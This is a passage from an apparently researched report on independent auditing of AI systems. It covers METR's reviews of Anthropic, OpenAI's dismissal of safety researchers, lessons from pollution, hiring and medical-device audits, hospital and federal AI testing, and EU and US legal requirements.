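METR has since disclosed further pressures. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the November team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before anyone moves between an auditor and the industry, which would have removed the conflict over the job offer but not the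 risk of losing access.

The argument for voluntary access is that it already exists, while few laws require anything like it. Four competing companies showed METR internal models that no outsider could have forced them to share. Brundage and colleagues add that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the work alone. METR's public criticism of Anthropic also suggests that its ties have not kept it from challenging companies. METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, and that it had redacted most of the best evidence.

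Gyges is right about authority. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor, METR could not get the top grade, because nobody else appoints it and it has no enforceable right of access. The objection about staffing is weaker if METR takes on narrow questions, as it did in November, but six people can't monitor a whole company.

The evidence on whether outside reviewers are independent is mixed, and may stay that way until a reviewer has very bad news to report. In each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the argument but agreed that the risk was low. Publishing such a review embarrasses the company somewhat. Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to redact the evidence or end METR's access if METR found that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use, which has not yet happened.

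### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

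The researchers then gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

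According to Chan, OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies but did not specify them.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The two accounts also overlap, since someone could break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI may have a good reason not to describe the information, but its silence leaves other employees unsure what they may say. The three researchers fear that the affair has discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access.

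Before an evaluator arrives, the company could reduce this risk for everyone by writing down which subjects staff may discuss without asking permission and naming someone to decide quickly on the rest. The evaluator could then report how often that person refused permission.

### What a hospital or court can use

Most of these reviews assess the risk of catastrophe, so their conclusions provide little evidence about whether a system is reliable enough for a hospital ward or a courtroom. A model that is far too weak to cause a catastrophe could still misread one in fifty referral letters.

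*Frontier AI Auditing* has a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should examine risks that include errors from unreliable performance, and they give false medical information as an example of a harmful failure. But an auditor working at the developer can't see the hospital's patients, its software or the staff who are supposed to catch mistakes. And if the developer has never claimed an error rate for triage, the auditor has none to verify.

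An inside review can give a buyer evidence about the developer. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could report whether it notifies customers, such as a court, before it replaces a model. The evaluator could also check whether the developer tells customers about failures it has found, and whether it publishes all of its test results or only the good ones. The miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report was a small error, but only someone with the underlying data would notice an error of that kind.

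Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. Under such a rule, a public hospital could ask the developer's auditors how many times the model changed in the past year and which drug-dose errors the company knows about. The hospital could use the answers to choose cases for a silent trial and decide when to repeat it, but it would still have to run the trial.

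## Studies of whether auditors find and report the truth

An outside review helps a hospital or regulator only if the reviewer finds what is wrong and reports it. Few researchers have tested whether auditors do this, because the test requires knowing the right answer independently of the audit. The best study concerns factory pollution, which a second inspector can measure again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

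Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

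- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old rules paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical plant cost about $800.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate got $700.

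Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The low fees suggest that some auditors never took the measurements.

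The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was under the new rules, so the change can't be due to better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A few extreme plants account for part of this, and the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the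 plants.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise when it began.

### What carries over to AI

Assessments of AI systems have the same conflict of interest. Evolv left out the worst result of a test it had commissioned, and METR depends on AI companies for access.

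Gujarat's approach to measurement is harder to transfer to AI. Its auditors measured named pollutants by a standard procedure and compared them with legal limits, while AI evaluators often have to choose the measure, the test cases and the pass mark themselves. Tests are easier to repeat on software than on a chimney, provided the vendor keeps the same version available, but the second tester has to allow for chance. If an auditor finds 10 errors in 500 cases and a second tester finds 20 in another 500, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 16 even if the system's error rate were the same in both tests. If each tested 2,000 cases and found the same percentages of errors, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

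Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, but many more could test a triage system on recorded calls. Someone must also have the power to assign auditors, which no one has when access is voluntary. If nobody penalises vendors for bad results, honest audits might improve the reports without improving the products.

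### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. As in the hiring audits that Raji and colleagues criticised, nobody has to test whether the software picks good employees.

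For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so other kinds of employer may differ.

The low count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 employers had software that the law covered, to 100%, if only the 18 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

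Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits. In 53% of them at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so employers did not hide every unfavourable result. The quality of the evidence was a bigger problem. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case they generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 however biased the real software is.

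In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose 25 more people applied in the example above, all women whose sex the employer had not recorded. If the software rejected all 25, the women's ratio would be 0.64 instead of 0.8, and if it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in turn and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

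The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

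The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the targets. More inspectors would help with employers that ignore the law, but a ratio based on random numbers would still not be evidence.

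### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system, which PIP needed in order to sell the implants in Europe.

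According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never looked at the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP used the wrong silicone.

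The court held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, while the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. The EU's newer medical device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of the products.

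Most AI vendors presumably won't deliberately deceive their certifiers, as PIP did. But a vendor can replace a tested model with a cheaper one for ordinary business reasons, and a certifier who reviews only the vendor's procedures might not notice. An unannounced check is easy for software, because the certifier can open an ordinary customer account and run some of the original test cases through it.

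### A trial procedure for AI assurance

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to give outside assessors of AI a standard procedure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes four steps:

1. The assessor identifies who filled each of six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects.
2. The assessor interviews them about every stage of the system's life, from the original purpose to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents.
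3. For each topic, the assessor grades both the process and its outcome on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
4. The assessor combines these into an overall grade and recommends improvements. The lowest overall grade is for inadequate access.

The team tried the procedure on two systems. The first labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second.

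The interviews revealed problems that a test of accuracy would miss. At the private firm, managers had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". One person who used the housing system wanted to know how its recommendations affected applicants but had no way to find out.

Six outside experts then heard a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. They liked that it covered both process and outcome, and one thought it would give organisations a shared idea of good practice. Another could not imagine any of their former employers volunteering for it. Some expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgements, and one thought the procedure was less suitable for general-purpose AI.

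This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They applied their own procedure, which they had partly designed around the first system, and recruited the experts through their own contacts. They also did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, so the trials barely tested the half of the procedure that concerns outcomes. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that funded the work. The trials show that an assessor can learn useful things from a few interviews, but they do not show that the final grade is right.

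### Whether two evaluators would agree

If two competent evaluators reach opposite conclusions about the same system, a buyer can't rely on either conclusion. No published study appears to have measured how often evaluators agree when they independently assess the same AI system. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers compared how they had sorted the themes in three interviews, but not how they would have graded a system.

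New York's experience suggests that agreement could be poor. The city and the Comptroller reached very different conclusions from the same 32 documents. Auditors also calculated the impact ratio differently. If each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group, the ratio can't exceed 1. But 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors had chosen a different group for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

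A study of agreement between evaluators would have to allow for chance. If two evaluators each pass 90% of systems at random, they will agree 82% of the time without examining anything. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since two of Gujarat's auditors could have agreed perfectly by each inventing a reading just below the limit. A better study would plant faults in a system, give it to several teams, and count how many faults each team found and reported.

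### The evidence for each remedy

Random assignment and pooled fees have the strongest evidence, although it comes from one experiment in another field. They probably have to be used together. Duflo and colleagues argue that an assigned auditor will still skip the work if the fee doesn't cover it, and that auditors will still benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose them. A health ministry could use the same approach by charging every vendor of triage software a fee, choosing evaluators at random and having some tests repeated.

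Accreditation has a poor record when used alone. Gujarat's auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. Under these rules, they still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Accreditation may keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little to stop competent ones from filing lenient reports when they gain from doing so.

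Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The repeated readings in Gujarat are the best evidence for this idea, and tentative evidence suggests that they worked independently of the other changes. When engineers began rechecking plants under the old rules, auditors whose work they had recently checked reported more accurately at those plants. But the overseer has to repeat some of the tests, because a review limited to published reports can miss as much as New York's review did.

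Legal protection would let researchers test products without fear of being sued, though Brundage and colleagues would limit it to people who follow good practice. The proposal is reasonable, since some of the most useful findings about AI products came from people no vendor had hired, but the case for it rests on argument rather than measured results. Protecting the audited company is a separate question. New York employers might publish more if nobody could use their audits against them in court, but job applicants would then lose a way to act on what the audits revealed.

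Insurers have a motive to learn the truth because they pay when a system causes harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from leading developers. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This supports having someone other than the audited company pay, but insurers lose money only on harms that lead to claims, which excludes a missed diagnosis that nobody traces to the software.

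### When a weak audit is worse than none

Some critics argue that a bad audit does more harm than no audit because people trust the result. Signs of this misplaced trust have appeared in New York. One vendor said its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. Early news coverage said the law made companies prove their software was free of bias.

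Whether a weak audit does harm depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 20 of every 100 triage systems on sale are not reliable enough. A weak audit catches 6 of them, while a hospital's own silent trial would catch 16. If hospitals would otherwise buy without testing, the audit reduces the number of unreliable systems in use from 20 to 14. If they would have run the trial but skip it because of the audit, the audit raises that number from 4 to 14.

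In Gujarat, the regulator already distrusted the audits and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the audits can't have given it much false confidence, but they were still nearly useless. Assuming auditors never reported a reading within the limit as above it, about a third of the readings they reported as within the limit were actually above it. Under the new rules, that share fell to about one in twelve. The regulator achieved this within two years using audit firms from the same market, which is a good reason to repair a weak audit system before abolishing it.

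An auditor can reduce false confidence by stating how many cases it tested, where they came from and what the audit left out. A hospital can then judge whether it still needs to run its own trial.

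## Surveys and legal duties: how often independent assessment takes place

A hospital that doubts a vendor's audit can test the product on its own patients. The American Hospital Association's yearly survey shows how many US hospitals say they do this testing. Nobody appears to have run a similar survey of courts, police forces or welfare offices. For other uses, the best evidence comes from an index of AI agents, studies of medical devices and a government review of 13 purchases.

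### Hospitals

Nong and colleagues analysed the association's 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly to forecast how inpatients would fare, according to Nong's school, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals with such models had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias.

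In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the apparent increase over Nong and colleagues' figures arises because the 2024 figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Counting only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models gives figures close to those from Nong and colleagues.

| Hospitals with predictive AI that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
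|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Testing therefore became more thorough, but few hospitals started testing for the first time. In 2024, 29% of the hospitals with predictive AI, or about a fifth of all hospitals, did not report testing most of their models for accuracy. About half of those hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models.

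The figures are self-reported, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, though analysts weighted the results to account for this. A check of 40 old records and a silent trial on thousands of patients would both count as testing, and the results don't show what the tests found. Hospitals also aren't third-party evaluators. They have less reason than the vendor to overstate how well a product works, but the managers who chose it may not want to find that it works badly.

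Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, earned higher margins or belonged to a health system. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* quotes a statement by Nong that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which may not suit local patients. For now, these hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a health system.

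### AI agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues searched the information publicly available on 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. They found documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information about such testing for 23 agents and no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25.

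Some developers may have commissioned tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company with good independent results would usually want customers to see them, so silence is some evidence that no such results exist. The index provides little information about reliability in high-stakes work because it leaves out specialised products such as agents for legal analysis.

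Published tests may also cover only part of the product. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers who document the underlying model but disclose little about the agent built on it. Only four of the 30 agents had their own safety evaluations.

### Medical devices

In *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 devices from the FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. For 148, the maker had tested the device on patients as they arrived, and 22 of those tests were randomised trials. Some makers may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals can't use those data to choose between products.

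Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) checked 950 authorised AI devices for recalls. Sixty devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls mostly affected devices without clinical validation, which suggests that tests on patients would have caught some of the faults earlier. The link could have other causes, since makers of widely used devices hear about more faults, and some recalls have nothing to do with the AI. The 890 devices without a recall may also have errors that nobody has noticed.

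### Federal purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four US federal departments and agencies. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how often agencies test what they buy. Officials at all four, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had too few technical experts and found it hard to decide how to test AI.

The cases show how a purchase can go ahead without a proper test. The disaster agency, FEMA, bought software to help communities plan for natural hazards. It used an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test the software after the award. Another FEMA system assessed building damage from aerial images. Officials noticed that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images, but they did not record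 either problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. FEMA has since retired both systems.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, acquired one chatbot it had not asked for when a vendor added it to maintenance-tracking software. When a vendor adds a feature this way, the buyer has no written requirement to test it against.

Other agencies did act on what they learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because it improved too little on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials on the Maven targeting programme gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts.

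### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it has a use on the Act's list, which includes hiring, credit, welfare benefits, policing and emergency triage. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level. The Act does not specify how many errors are too many for any particular use.

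The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must check a system before it goes on sale. The EU amended this article in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules had been due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Type of system | Who checks it | Applies from |
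|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | An outside body, or the maker if it has fully applied EU-approved standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the EU AI Act's rules for a maker that checks its own system. The maker confirms that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documents against the Act, and verifies that it developed the system as those documents describe. Nobody outside the company has to look at the system before it goes on sale, although regulators can investigate later.

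Notified bodies, organisations that a government has designated for the purpose, carry out outside checks. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality-management system and the technical documents, and can see the training and test data where relevant. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run its own. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. The maker normally chooses the notified body, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

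A notified body must therefore judge whether a system's accuracy is appropriate for the purpose its maker states, but doesn't have to establish whether the system is reliable enough for a particular hospital, with its patients and staff.

Who assesses the triage system depends on how it is classified. Emergency triage is a listed use, so the maker could approve the system without outside review. But if the software also counts as a medical device, as software that assesses symptoms often does, under the 2026 amendments it must go through the medical-device procedure, which usually involves a notified body.

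Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption could discourage a company from replacing an old model with a more reliable one, because the replacement would have to meet the full requirements.

### What US law requires

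For medical devices, the FDA comes closest to an independent judge of reliability, because it assesses a product for a stated use and can keep it off the market. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA's reviewers mainly examine tests that the maker ran, and they judge the device against the older product rather than against the limit a particular hospital would set. Nobody has to repeat the tests at the hospital that buys the device.

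The FDA can also approve a maker's plan for future updates, including how the maker will test them. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after release. With such a plan, small changes don't each need a full review, but the plan's value depends on how demanding the agreed tests are.

The main rules for the federal government's own AI systems are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which GAO describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights or safety. Agencies had a year to begin testing these systems before use, assessing their effects and monitoring them, or else stop using them, though agencies can grant waivers.

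The memorandum requires an independent review, but the reviewer can work for the same agency, provided they did not help develop the system. Such a review would typically score 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for control of the auditor. The agency also decides what error rate is acceptable and whether its system counts as high-impact, much as employers decide whether New York City's hiring-audit law covers their software. The memorandum does require a test that reflects the intended use, which most of the laws on AI developers do not.

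California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither requires an outside audit or covers everyday errors such as a misread referral letter.

### Reports of failures after deployment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI. A provider has 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the gravest kinds, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Few companies are therefore likely to have a clear duty to report until December 2027.

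In the United States, a hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the maker if a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death. Makers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. These duties don't cover software that isn't legally a medical device, such as some tools that summarise records.

Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reported in August that health-care providers could now notify ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, of AI-related risks. The network could collect cases that the FDA's rules miss, such as an AI-generated summary with an invented allergy. If five hospitals report the same fault in the same product, ECRI could recognise a pattern in what each hospital had taken for an isolated mistake.

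However, ECRI can't compel anyone to report, and its reports, like NHTSA's crash reports, can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of how often people use each product. Reports could increase because AI is making more errors, because more hospitals are using it, or because staff have become better at spotting mistakes.

### Cost, delay and the shortage of evaluators

Small hospitals have a strong argument against being required to test everything themselves. The smallest rural hospitals in the United States have no more than 25 beds. Even with every bed full and an average stay of four days, such a hospital would need almost five years to collect the 11,000 stays that a test of a sepsis alarm can require. The vendor would probably have replaced the product by then.

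Twenty such hospitals testing together would need about three months. A shared test centre could organise the testing and pay for specialists whom no hospital could afford alone. The result would be an average, so the system might still perform much worse at a hospital with unusual patients. Each hospital could compare its first few hundred cases with the shared result, which would reveal a large difference but not a small one.

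Cost matters less when a system makes many important decisions. If a silent trial of the triage system cost $200,000, that would be one dollar per call in the system's first year. The same trial would make no sense for software that suggests appointment times at one clinic. This difference supports Kalkar and colleagues' proposal that assessment duties rise with the stakes. The EU follows that principle only partly. It lets the maker of an AI system used in welfare approve the system without an outside check, even though an error can leave a family without income.

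There is a shortage of evaluators. The EU cited delays in technical standards and national arrangements for assessment as reasons for postponing its rules. As a partial remedy, it lets organisations that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, provided that regulators have checked their independence and competence. These organisations must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028. The European Commission can also extend outside checks to other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and how many notified bodies are available. But without a firm date for such an extension, few organisations have a reason to train evaluators for those uses.

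Companies also object that testing delays useful products, but much of the testing can happen before a sale or in a silent trial, while patients keep their current care. By August 2027 each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under a regulator's supervision before release. A sandbox helps the developer more than the buyer, unless the buyer can see the results.

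Public buyers can demand evidence without waiting for new laws. A second White House memorandum, M-25-22, tells federal agencies to include testing requirements in their AI contracts and encourages them to test products before buying. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, the test data should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. GSA already tests the performance of leading models for a platform that other agencies can use, so each agency doesn't have to repeat the basic tests. An agency that wants to use one of those models to decide benefit claims would still need to have it tested on such claims.

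A small agency may have too little bargaining power to demand such a test, or may buy through an existing contract that doesn't allow it, as FEMA did. GSA could solve both problems through the government-wide contracts that agencies buy from. Those contracts could give every buyer the right to test the product on its own cases, publish the results and receive notice before the vendor changes the model.
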